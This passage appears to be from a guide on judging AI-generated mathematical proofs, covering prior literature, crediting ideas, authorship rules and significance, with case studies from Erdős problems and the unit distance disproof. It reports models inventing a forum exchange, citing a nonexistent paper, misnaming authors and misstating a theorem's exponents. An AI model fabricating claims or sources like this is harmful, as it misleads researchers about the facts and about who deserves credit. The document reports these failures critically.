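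Feng and colleagues write that results by human mathematicians very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. They think it happens so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions are so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them.

If a question has a short solution by standard methods, more people are likely to have found it before. They are also less likely to have published it under a title that names the question, and more likely to have put it in a remark, set it as a competition problem or not written it down. When someone runs a model on hundreds of problems, it mostly solves those with short solutions, so its results are the most likely to have predecessors, and those predecessors are the hardest to find.

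Feng and colleagues even find it highly plausible that people had already discovered all the AI solutions that still seem new, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but never published them because they didn't seem important enough. Nobody can fully test this, because a literature search can't find an unpublished proof. Even if they are right, the solutions would still be new to the literature. But if a solution is a special case of a published theorem, somebody may still find that theorem.

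An AI solution is more likely to be new if specialists are known to have worked on the problem, because one of them would probably have come across any published solution. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* warns that many AI solutions have been less original than they appeared. It also reports that Price, with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, solved a problem that world-class mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Their failure is evidence that the result is new. A reviewer should therefore find out who has worked on a problem, and search longest when nobody seems to have.

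## Crediting ideas and naming an author

Finding an earlier solution settles who gets the credit for a result, but not whose ideas a new proof uses or who will answer for errors in the paper. In ordinary mathematics, readers can mostly tell both from the list of authors. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations from 16 researchers, lists among the discipline's values that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. When a model writes the proof, credit and responsibility can belong to different people, and some of the people who deserve credit may not be named.

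Li's paper on Erdős Problem 306, which asks for fractions as sums of 1/n with each n a product of two primes, has a different answer to each question:

| Question | Answer for Li's paper |
|---|---|
| Whose result is it? | Yuren Tang's. Tang's Lean development was the first proof, though it assumes two published estimates about primes. |
| Whose ideas does the proof use? | Tang's for the overall method. The new construction is Li's, with substantial help from AI tools. |
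| Who answers for the text? | Li, who accepts responsibility for all of it. |

### What a Lean file records

A Lean proof cites lemmas by names that need not mention who proved them. Claude Chevalley and Ewald Warning proved a theorem about polynomial equations in the 1930s. Mathlib's version for several equations is called `char_dvd_card_solutions_of_sum_lt`, which abbreviates what the theorem states. An author can name Chevalley and Warning in a comment, but the kernel never receives comments, so crediting the wrong people, or no one, does not affect whether the file passes.

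Many ideas are not lemmas. Li had tried and failed to solve Problem 306 with the circle method, which counts solutions by adding up waves. Li then read Tang's source code and saw that the method could work. Such a strategy has no name in Lean that another file could cite. Li wrote that the paper "would not exist without" Tang's development and listed which parts of the method came from it.

### Clique-avoiding codes

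In a short chapter subtitled "a cautionary tale", part of the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan described what happens when an author doesn't know there is someone to credit. They had been curious for years about a question that arose from work on error-correcting codes and that its originators had never published.

A network links some pairs of n points. A clique is a network in which two or more points are all linked to one another and there are no other links. A parity check is a list of pairs, and a network passes the check if it contains an even number of them. The problem is to find the smallest number of checks such that no clique passes them all. For three points, one check is enough. It lists all three pairs, and every clique contains either one or three of them, both odd numbers. For four points, a check listing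 every pair fails because the clique on all four points has six links, and the smallest number is two.

GPT-5 quickly found that about n checks are enough. If someone draws n checks at random, each clique passes all of them with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>. There are fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> cliques, so on average fewer than one passes every check, and some choice of n checks must rule out every clique.

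GPT-5 then gave a series of faulty arguments that fewer checks would not be enough. At one point it wrote that one of the two men had asked the question on an online forum and received the answer n. He had not asked, and n is wrong. When they challenged another of its arguments, it produced a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 checks are necessary, rounded down if n is odd.

The proof uses the Chevalley–Warning theorem, which implies that a system of polynomial equations modulo 2 has an even number of solutions if the equations' degrees add up to less than the number of variables. Give each point a variable that is 1 if the point is in the group and 0 otherwise. The number of listed pairs inside the group is then a polynomial of degree 2, so r checks give r equations whose degrees add up to at most 2r. One more equation, of degree 1, requires the group to have an even number of points.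 If 2r + 1 is less than n, the number of solutions is even. The empty group is one solution, so there must be another, and it has at least two points. Its clique passes every check. So r must be at least (n − 1)/2 and, since r is a whole number, at least n/2 rounded down.

Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a set of checks of exactly this size. They were excited to have an exact answer, especially as an AI had supplied half of it. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier in a short paper, *Graph-Codes*. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. They don't say how they came across the paper. GPT-5 Pro named it in a later session, but they already knew of it by then, and the prompt asked what the model knew about the question instead of asking for a proof.

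Alon therefore gets the credit for the answer and for the proof that fewer checks are not enough. His proof that this many checks are enough differs from theirs, so they could still present their construction as a second proof. Formal verification would not have changed this, because both halves of the argument were correct.

Guruswami and Gopalan conclude that GPT-5 apparently reproduced Alon's proof and passed it on "without realizing its source". That is plausible, but a matching proof doesn't establish it. The argument is a few lines long and relies on a classical theorem, so someone else could easily find it independently. In other attempts GPT-5 set up the problem in the same way but derived weaker bounds, which is a little surprising if it had the finished proof to draw on. Alon gets the credit whether GPT-5 recalled the proof or worked it out, because he published first.

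### "Subconscious plagiarism" and reasoning logs

Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces knowledge from its training without naming the source. The term is loose, since a model doesn't intend to deceive and may have no record of where a step came from. But the person who publishes the proof appears to claim the idea and can look for its source.

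Feng and colleagues scanned Aletheia's reasoning logs for the three problems they classed as independent rediscoveries, to check that it had not taken the solution directly from the earlier publication. A log records what a model wrote while working and which documents it opened, so it can prove dependence, for example if the model opened the paper containing the solution.

A clean log is much weaker evidence, because the log does not cover training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Aletheia may have absorbed a published solution during training, or through an intermediate source that repeats the argument under another name. A model may also use a step without recording where it learned it.

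Other evidence can support a log that shows no web search. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function by small steps, and asked it to improve the main theorem. That version proved a certain property for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the function curves. GPT-5 Pro extended this to 1.5/L. A later version, already online, had reached the best possible value, 1.75/L. Bubeck checked the log and found no web search. The model's proof also differed considerably from the published one, and the paper was too recent to be in the training data. If GPT-5 Pro had produced the 1.75/L proof word for word, the log would have been much less convincing.

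Tracing sources takes time. Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI "accelerating science" usually rest on successful cases and leave out the hours people spend checking output, correcting subtle errors and searching for possible plagiarism.

### Wrong references and familiar arguments

When a model does name a source, the name may be wrong even if the mathematics is sound. Problem 652 concerns n points in the plane, each with a count of the different distances from it to the others. Erdős asked, in effect, whether the k-th smallest count must become a large multiple of √n as k grows.

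Aletheia's proof takes the k points with the smallest counts, draws circles around them through all the other points, and applies a theorem that limits how many times points can lie on curves. Aletheia attributed the theorem to a 1992 work by Pach and Sharir, but Feng and colleagues could not find it there. Pach and Sharir proved a similar theorem in 1998, with exponents 3/5 and 4/5 where Aletheia had 2/3 and 2/3. With the correct exponents, the multiple of √n grows at least like the fourth root of k. Aletheia's exponents would give the square root of k, a stronger claim that the 1998 theorem doesn't support. Either growth rate is enough to answer Erdős's question with a yes.

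A Lean version would have exposed the wrong exponents, because its author would have had to prove the theorem or state it as an assumption. The wrong date would have remained in a comment, which Lean does not check.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, describes a similar exchange in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. GPT-5 Pro justified one step with a variant of a known theorem but gave no details. When he asked for them, it cited a paper that doesn't exist, by an author who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it cited a paper that, as far as he can tell, contains exactly the result he wanted, but it gave the wrong authors' names. If he had copied that reference, the mathematics would have been right but the wrong people would have been credited. The remark about Erdős and Hajnal in the proof for Problem 75 was worse, because there was no such result to credit.

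In other cases an earlier author had supplied the approach but not the solution. GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 205 with an argument that, according to Feng and colleagues, appears similar in spirit to a heuristic one Wouter van Doorn had posted in the problem's discussion on Bloom's website. Van Doorn's argument made the answer plausible but did not prove it. The model's solution to Problem 401 appears to draw on earlier work by Carl Pomerance, who returned to the subject after the solution came out. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce both solutions and co-wrote the paper with Feng, stresses how closely they follow human arguments.

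Feng and colleagues still list both problems as autonomous resolutions. "Autonomous" here means that nobody guided the model to the answer during the session, and a solution can be autonomous in this sense even if it draws on ideas from van Doorn or Pomerance. An announcement that uses the word should also credit those ideas, because readers may otherwise assume they were the model's own.

Sometimes an idea has no particular author to credit. Part of Problem 935 asks about consecutive whole numbers and the prime factors that divide them more than once. Aletheia's solution begins with pairs of neighbours such as 8 and 9, or 288 and 289, in which every prime factor occurs at least twice. The equation x² − 8y² = 1 gives infinitely many such pairs. Feng and colleagues say that experts certainly know this solution and that it is at the level of a graduate exercise, although they found no earlier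 publication that answers Erdős's question. They refer readers to a recent paper on such pairs and to a remark by Kurt Mahler listed under another Erdős problem. This is a reasonable way to credit common knowledge, because it shows readers where the idea is familiar without attributing it to one person.

### Who signs the paper

Feng and colleagues hold that mathematics papers should always be written by people, even when the AI-generated content is fully correct, because an author must be accountable for the precision of the mathematics and the integrity of the presentation, including the attributions, and only people can bear that responsibility. For their own paper, they rewrote Aletheia's solutions, keeping the core logic and adding remarks where the original was wrong. One of these remarks covers the error in the reference for Problem 652.

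In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Quanta Magazine reports that the paper with the original solution names its author only as "OpenAI". Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, says the result is correct but challenges mathematical norms, including those for crediting ideas.

Naming the company as the author made some sense, because a list of employees would have misstated where the proof came from if no employee found it. A company can also correct or withdraw a paper. But readers can't tell from a company's name whether anyone has read the proof closely, or whom to ask about a doubtful step or a missing reference. In this case, nine mathematicians supplied much of what was missing in a companion paper, where they commented on the proof's correctness and importance and presented a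 streamlined version. Most AI-written proofs will not get this much attention from leading mathematicians.

Some people who use these tools think the models deserve more credit than they get. Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that "a lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas were not his. He works through a model's idea until he understands it, then simplifies and generalises it. If such a paper carried only his name and no explanation, readers would credit him with ideas he says he didn't have.

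Bloom is more worried about papers that nobody understands. He told the magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages for which an AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote the text, and that "no human has read it". Liam Price, Barreto's collaborator, says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions. He and Barreto found mathematicians to verify them, and the two are co-authors with Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others of a paper on Problem 1196, one of the more significant results. A joint paper like this can include both someone who obtained the proof and someone able to answer for it.

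These positions conflict mainly because a name under a title has always meant both credit and responsibility. If names stand only for responsibility, only people who can defend the paper should sign it, and the text can credit the model. This addresses van Doorn's concern, since he can write that the ideas came from a model without listing it as an author. It also means no one is pressured to claim ideas to justify signing.

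### Rules in force and proposals

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a public server, before peer review. Its code of conduct makes each person who signs a paper fully responsible for all its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated", according to Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, quoted in Research Information. In May 2026 he announced stricter penalties. Authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output. According to The Decoder, this evidence includes invented references and remarks that the model addressed to its user, and any new submissions after the ban must first pass peer review. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that adding an author without their knowledge is major misconduct. The server typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be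 listed.

Dietterich's list of what authors must answer for, quoted by 404 Media, includes plagiarised content and incorrect references. The ban will deter carelessness more than subconscious plagiarism, because anyone can see that a reference doesn't exist, but nothing in a correct proof shows that it happens to match a paper by Alon. Guruswami and Gopalan had questioned the model closely, so they would not have looked careless.

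Journals set their own rules, and the most explicit general one comes from medicine. In *Use of AI by Authors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) rules out chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also requires authors to describe how they used AI in both the cover letter and the paper.

For mathematics, the main proposal is the declaration of 2 June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union and the Mathlib Initiative have endorsed. Alper and colleagues ask authors to include a section disclosing the tools they used, and say that many journals, publishers and professional organisations already have guidelines for such sections. They also ask the professional societies to lead in setting rules for disclosure, attribution and authorship. An author therefore has to check the particular journal's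 policy.

The declaration gives credit and responsibility only to people, so a paper signed "OpenAI" doesn't fit it. Only the human authors are responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the citations. Because automated tools are known to attribute ideas badly, the declaration requires authors to actively look for the sources that made a result possible, and to say so in the paper if they can't attribute it satisfactorily. This last requirement deals with subconscious plagiarism better than arXiv's penalties do, because an honest author can always meet it. But nothing enforces it, so it works only if journals or referees insist on it.

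### What an adequate disclosure contains

A sentence such as "we used AI tools in preparing this paper" tells the reader almost nothing. Mayer, whose November 2026 paper compares two ways of describing a text briefly, gives one of the more detailed statements so far: a paragraph in the introduction and a longer appendix. Li's statement on Problem 306 is shorter. It lists the tasks for which Li used "AI assistants", from exploring constructions to writing the Lean code, but names no model. Li's account of what came from Tang, on the other hand, is more careful than most papers give. Between them the two papers contain nearly everything a reader needs:

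| What to state | How the two papers state it |
|---|---|
| Who posed the question | Mayer: Kosoy, in an earlier paper |
| Which systems, in which versions | Mayer: Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
| What each system found | Mayer: Codex found the first upper bound of order n<sup>1/4</sup>, with an extra logarithmic factor. Claude Opus found the first lower bound that nearly matches it, and later the present proof of the upper bound. |
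| What the author did | Mayer: chose the question, asked for a better exponent and simpler proofs, and selected the proofs to publish |
| Which checks took place, and what they caught | Mayer: Lean checked the paper's own argument. Codex audited the whole paper four times, and three of the audits found errors, since corrected. |
| What a person read, and how closely | Mayer: the main text in full, the appendices "at the level of their arguments", and the Lean statements of the three main results |
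| Whose ideas the proof uses | Li: a list of what the proof adopts from Tang, what it does differently and what is new |
| Who is responsible | Both: the author |

Authors are most tempted to exaggerate the entry on what a person read. In the introduction, Mayer reports having "reviewed the appendix proofs". According to the more exact appendix on AI use, Mayer followed those arguments but checked only particular ones in detail, and found in one case that a proof lacked a converse. The exact account lets a referee concentrate on the steps that neither Lean nor a person has examined closely. Mayer also compared the Lean versions of the three main results with the printed text, which the kernel can't do.

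Mayer names the system behind each of the main steps, but the statement doesn't say which papers the systems consulted or whether anyone searched for the origin of their ideas. It also gives no prompts. Someone who wanted to know whether the construction for the lower bound resembles an older one would have to start from nothing. An author can close this gap by publishing the prompts and logs, as Feng and colleagues undertook to do for Aletheia's raw output, and by adding a short passage on sources. For the proof about clique-avoiding codes, if Guruswami and Gopalan had published before they learned of Alon's paper, it could have read:

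> GPT-5 supplied the proof that n/2 checks are necessary, and we checked it ourselves. In a separate session on the date below, we asked the model for earlier work on the question, and it listed none. We do not know whether the argument follows a source in the model's training data. We would be grateful for references.

The third sentence would have required them to hold that separate session, and GPT-5 Pro might then have named *Graph-Codes* before publication.

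## Judging whether the result matters

A theorem can be valid, relevant, new and properly credited and still interest nobody. Anyone can write down an equation at random, ask whether it has solutions, and have a model prove the answer in Lean. An author who calls a result important needs further evidence, mostly from what other mathematicians think of it and do with it.

### What mathematicians weigh

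Mathematicians usually consider how hard a problem was, whether capable people had tried it, whether the proof contains a method that works elsewhere, what follows from the theorem, and what the proof helps people to understand. A result can do well on some of these counts and badly on others. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled a famous problem when they proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, but their proof was controversial because it relied on a massive computer calculation. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people wanted to understand why the theorem holds as well as to know that it does.

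The geometer Thurston held that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding, not to meet a "production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". His example was his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved several dramatic theorems, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising others to stay out because he was "cleaning it out". Interesting questions remained, he wrote, but his papers assumed background that few readers had, and people who needed credit for theorems saw little to gain. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes on how he thought about them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and readers ran many seminars on the notes.

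Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. They have a point, since someone who needs a theorem as one step in a larger proof can use it without knowing why it holds, and a kernel's check is enough for that. Still, Thurston's view has lasted. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses Thurston's remark about quotas as an epigraph and holds that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding.

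In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) divides problem solving into five stages: solving the problem, verifying the solution, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and adding it to the textbooks, often with a better proof. When Lean accepts a proof, the first two stages are complete. Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. He argues that progress on one stage used to bring progress on the others in most cases, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of all five. Once models can produce solutions in bulk, that number can rise while the other stages fall behind.

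### Why a problem's age tells you little

Announcements of AI solutions often mention how long a problem had been open, but that figure includes the years when nobody worked on it. Many of Erdős's questions never had a specialist's full attention. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao said that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", which is tedious work that people don't want to do. Feng and colleagues say their new solutions were to problems of this kind.

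Some people then concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. To correct them, Bloom published a list of his top ten on 16 April 2026, including the unit distance problem, and pointed out that mathematicians had studied many of the problems intensively for decades.

Knowing who has tried to solve a problem is more informative. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. Prize money is a rougher guide to how much Erdős himself cared about a problem. Bloom traces a $300 offer for the unit distance problem to 1982 and a $500 offer to 1995.

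The length of a formal proof is no better a guide to whether a result matters than age is. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a system for translating papers into Lean, reports a 14,831-line version of the unit distance theorem. An independent version by another system, Aleph Prover, takes roughly 33,000 lines. Both versions prove the same theorem and assume the same two earlier results without proof.

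### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Equally spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid does better. The distance between two grid points is the square root of a² + b², where a and b are whole numbers, so it helps to choose a distance whose square is a sum of two squares in many ways. Since 5 = 1² + 2², a grid point has 8 others at distance √5. At distance √65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and at distance √1105 it has 32. Shrinking the grid turns the chosen distance into 1.

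The number of pairs per point in such grids grows without bound as *n* increases, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*, even *n*<sup>0.001</sup>. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs is at most *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> once *n* is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times *n*<sup>4/3</sup>.

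The internal model's counterexample, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May, shows that for some fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many *n*, there are *n* points with at least *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs at distance 1.

The construction starts from the grid. Its points correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The prime 5 factors among these numbers as (2 + i)(2 − i). The ratio of the two factors is (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance exactly 1 from zero, so adding it to any point moves the point by 1. Other primes that factor this way give more unit steps.

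The model replaced these numbers with the members of larger number fields, systems that contain the fractions and the solutions of certain polynomial equations. The degree of a field is the number of fractions needed to specify one member, and for Erdős's grid it is 2. The model used an infinite sequence of fields of growing degree, in which the same few primes factor into more and more pieces. The number of points and the number of unit steps available from a typical point both grow exponentially with the degree, so the number of steps is at least a fixed power of the number of points, which the conjecture ruled out. The argument needs fields in which the obstacles to finding unit steps stay small. Number theorists already knew how to build such fields using a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich.

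According to *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026), Lijie Chen obtained the proof at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it. They then asked Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who knew the Golod–Shafarevich theory, to check it too. Litt writes that he quickly convinced himself it was correct in the companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

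Timothy Gowers wrote there that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He thought no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that. Jacob Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal. Litt, who had found earlier AI results interesting mainly as signs of what might come, called it the first one that excited him in itself.

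The nine judged different aspects of the result. Alon and Bloom knew the problem and its history. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar had never heard of the problem, and praised the number theory. Gowers said that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. A reviewer who asked only number theorists would learn that the argument is beautiful, but not that geometers had wanted the answer for 80 years.

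### How hard it was

Sawin explains why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger field and let the number of points grow. Every such field gives essentially the same bound as the grid, so anyone who tried this would see no reason to try a whole sequence of fields. Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree, without success. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary", with too many choices and little intuition to guide them.

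Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas he thought a proof would need a major new idea.

His research group measures difficulty by how much help an expert would need. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t* to finish the proof, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*. The first term is exponential because an expert without the hints could try every possible set, and ten bits of hints mean 1,024 attempts. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which takes only one bit but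 is surprising. The next would be to generalise the grid. Sawin suggested a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded, though the rest of the proof would probably still be more than an exercise.

Gowers admits he is speculating, but he guesses that the complete list is fairly short. He thinks it would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related question, how few *different* distances *n* points can have.

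Wood goes further and believes that if the same experts had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had spent as much time on it as they spent reading the model's proof, they would have found one. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives her view some support. The system produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea without internet access. However, its developers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that a model could solve the problem. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

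On this evidence, specialists could have found the proof but lacked a reason to look for it. That affects what the result shows about the model, but it doesn't make the answer less interesting to geometers.

### What people did with it next

The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. *n* raised to that power is twice as large as *n* only when *n* has about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits. Within days Sawin had sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014. ScienceAlert reports that even his version only starts to beat earlier arrangements at around 10<sup>2,000,000</sup> points. Nobody will ever draw such a set, so the result matters only because it corrected a false belief and introduced a method.

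The method soon proved useful on the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how many different sums and different products can be made from two members of a finite set of numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different sums and 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 have 55 sums and 19 products. The conjecture is that the larger of the two counts is always nearly the square of the size of the set. More precisely, for every ε > 0, a large enough set of size *N* must have at least *N*<sup>2−ε</sup> sums or *N*<sup>2−ε</sup> products.

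Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) had found arbitrarily large sets of real numbers that violate the sum-product conjecture, as they report in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers. They too used number fields whose degree grows with the size of the set. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the same kind of construction cannot produce a counterexample inside any one fixed field. The growing degree is therefore essential to this kind of counterexample, and it also took the unit distance construction beyond Erdős's bound.

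For any AI proof, Bloom asks whether it has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. His answer for this one was a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has much more to offer discrete geometry than people had suspected. But it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which proving the conjecture true would probably have required.

### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in {6, 10, 15}. Mathematicians measure its size by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every member *a*. Erdős's Problem 1196, posed in 1966, concerns how large this total can be when all the members are large. Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro in just over 80 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026).

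The proof's approach surprised specialists. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who had worked on the problem usually began by restating it in terms of probability, whereas the model kept to the original language of whole numbers. Tao says its solution still implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University compared the approach to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

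Litt called the result "reasonably interesting", a description he would not give the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. He told Castelvecchi that he was relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved in mathematics so far, and criticised the hype. Yet he thinks the sceptics are wrong about AI's future in the field. Since the models can draw on far more mathematics than any person and can run without rest, he is puzzled that they are not already making big discoveries.

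Lichtman and Tao co-wrote the paper on Problem 1196, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), so they have a stake in the result. Another co-author, Boris Alexeev, gives OpenAI as his address. Lichtman and Tao's praise may still be right, but a reviewer should give extra weight to Litt's milder verdict and to what mathematicians outside the group eventually do with the link to probability.

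### The missing denominator

In his essay, Tao writes that most public evidence about AI in mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias, because people announce successes and not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and whether the literature already contained much of the answer. He had told Quanta Magazine in April that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

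Suppose two companies each announce a proof of an open problem. The first tried only that problem, and the second tried 500 and solved one. The two theorems may be equally important, but the second company's success is much weaker evidence that its model can solve the next problem. It also suggests that the solved problem was among the easiest of the 500. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded on nine of 353 statements, about 2.5 per cent. If Tsoukalas and colleagues had announced only the nine successes, readers would not have known the rate.

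Alon and colleagues write that OpenAI's model generated the mathematics of the unit distance proof "in one shot". That describes the work on this problem, but not how many other problems the model had tried. Wood adds that the result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. For Lean proofs, a kernel removes most of the worry about wrong claims, but there is no public count of the proofs it rejects.

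Fixing the problems in advance is a better way to find the rate. In First Proof, an independent test of AI systems, mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. For the second batch, in 2026, experts refereed the answers of four systems to ten problems. Seven problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. Tao cites this as evidence gathered under controlled conditions. A problem counted if any of the four systems solved it, so an individual system may have solved fewer than seven.

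### Is significance only a matter of opinion?

Nobody can compute significance, and experts disagree about what mathematics is for. *As Thurston Says*, a study of how people have used Thurston's essay, contrasts it with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose use of computers suggests a very different picture of mathematical practice. It doesn't follow that one judgment is as good as another. In the unit distance case, the experts' views and the later work separate several questions:

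| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Did specialists care about the problem before the proof? | Yes. Alon and Bloom both cite a 2005 book that calls it possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry. |
| Is the proof good mathematics? | Those of the nine who assessed it agree that it is. |
| Did it take deep insight? | They differ. Shankar sees original, ingenious ideas, while Gowers and Wood think that experts with a few hints, or a reason to look, could have found it. |
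| Does the method work on other problems? | Later work has settled this. It led to the disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. |
| Will it change discrete geometry? | Bloom expects a major impact, but it is too early to tell. |

The agreement among the nine is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI published their remarks alongside its own paper. In July Tsimerman announced that he would join an AI company, which Quanta Magazine identifies as OpenAI and Plus Magazine (2026) as Google DeepMind. Bloom and Sawin, who wrote the sum-product paper with two colleagues, are also among the nine. But others can check their disproof and build on it, as Lemley and Chew did, so it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill towards OpenAI.

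If AI models keep solving a subject's open problems, specialists may leave it, and fewer people will remain to understand the solutions. Alon told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped working on Erdős problems, because "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore". Many mathematicians similarly left the study of foliations after Thurston proved his theorems about them.

### Assessing a new result

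For an ordinary AI proof, no group of nine experts will volunteer a verdict, so the author or reviewer has to ask for one. It is best to approach at least one person who knows the problem and one who knows the methods. Neither should be an author, or work for the company whose model produced the proof. A question such as "is this important?" invites politeness. More specific questions get more useful answers:

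1. Had you heard of the problem, and do you know anyone who tried it?
2. Which step would you not have thought of, and what hint would have led you to it?
3. What can you do now that you could not do before?

The second question is necessary because the text of an AI-written proof gives little sign of which steps are hard. Tao notes that human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. Models often write up the hard steps as smoothly as the routine ones, or explain trivial steps at length and rush through the new idea.

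To look for consequences, the reviewer can search for papers that assume the statement or list it as an open problem. Evidence of reuse takes longer to appear. A citation in a list of recent AI results is weak evidence that a result matters. It is stronger evidence if someone outside the original group uses the method to prove something else, as happened within five months for the unit distance construction. Most results will never be reused this way, which is also true of most theorems that people prove.

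The reviewer should also ask the person who ran the model how many problems it tried, how many attempts it made at this one, and how many of its claimed proofs were wrong. Without these figures, the announcement should not present the result as evidence of what the model can usually do.

As a last test, Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result, even one a proof assistant has verified, unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. This is strict as a rule for all publication, since a verified theorem can be useful to people who don't understand its proof. It is reasonable for anyone who wants to call a result significant, because an author who can't explain the proof can't say what is new in it.

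## Erdős Problem 728 taken through all the checks

In January 2026, days after the mistaken claim about Problem 333, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Problem 728 to Bloom's website. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the site's most prolific commenter, later wrote up the proof and the story behind it. His account shows who answered each of the five questions for this one result.

### The question and its proof

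The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! = 24. Problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and focuses on the gap a + b − n, the amount by which a + b exceeds n. For n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, the gap is 2, and 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440. For n = 8, a = 6 and b = 4, the gap is also 2, but 6!·4! = 17,280 does not divide 8!·2! = 80,640.

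Erdős had proved that a!·b! can divide n! only if the gap a + b − n is below a fixed multiple of log n. Near the end of *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*, Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975) asked whether the gap can be larger when n! is multiplied by the extra factor (a + b − n)!. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) answers with a theorem that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many solutions in which the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n and neither a nor b is close to 0 or to n.

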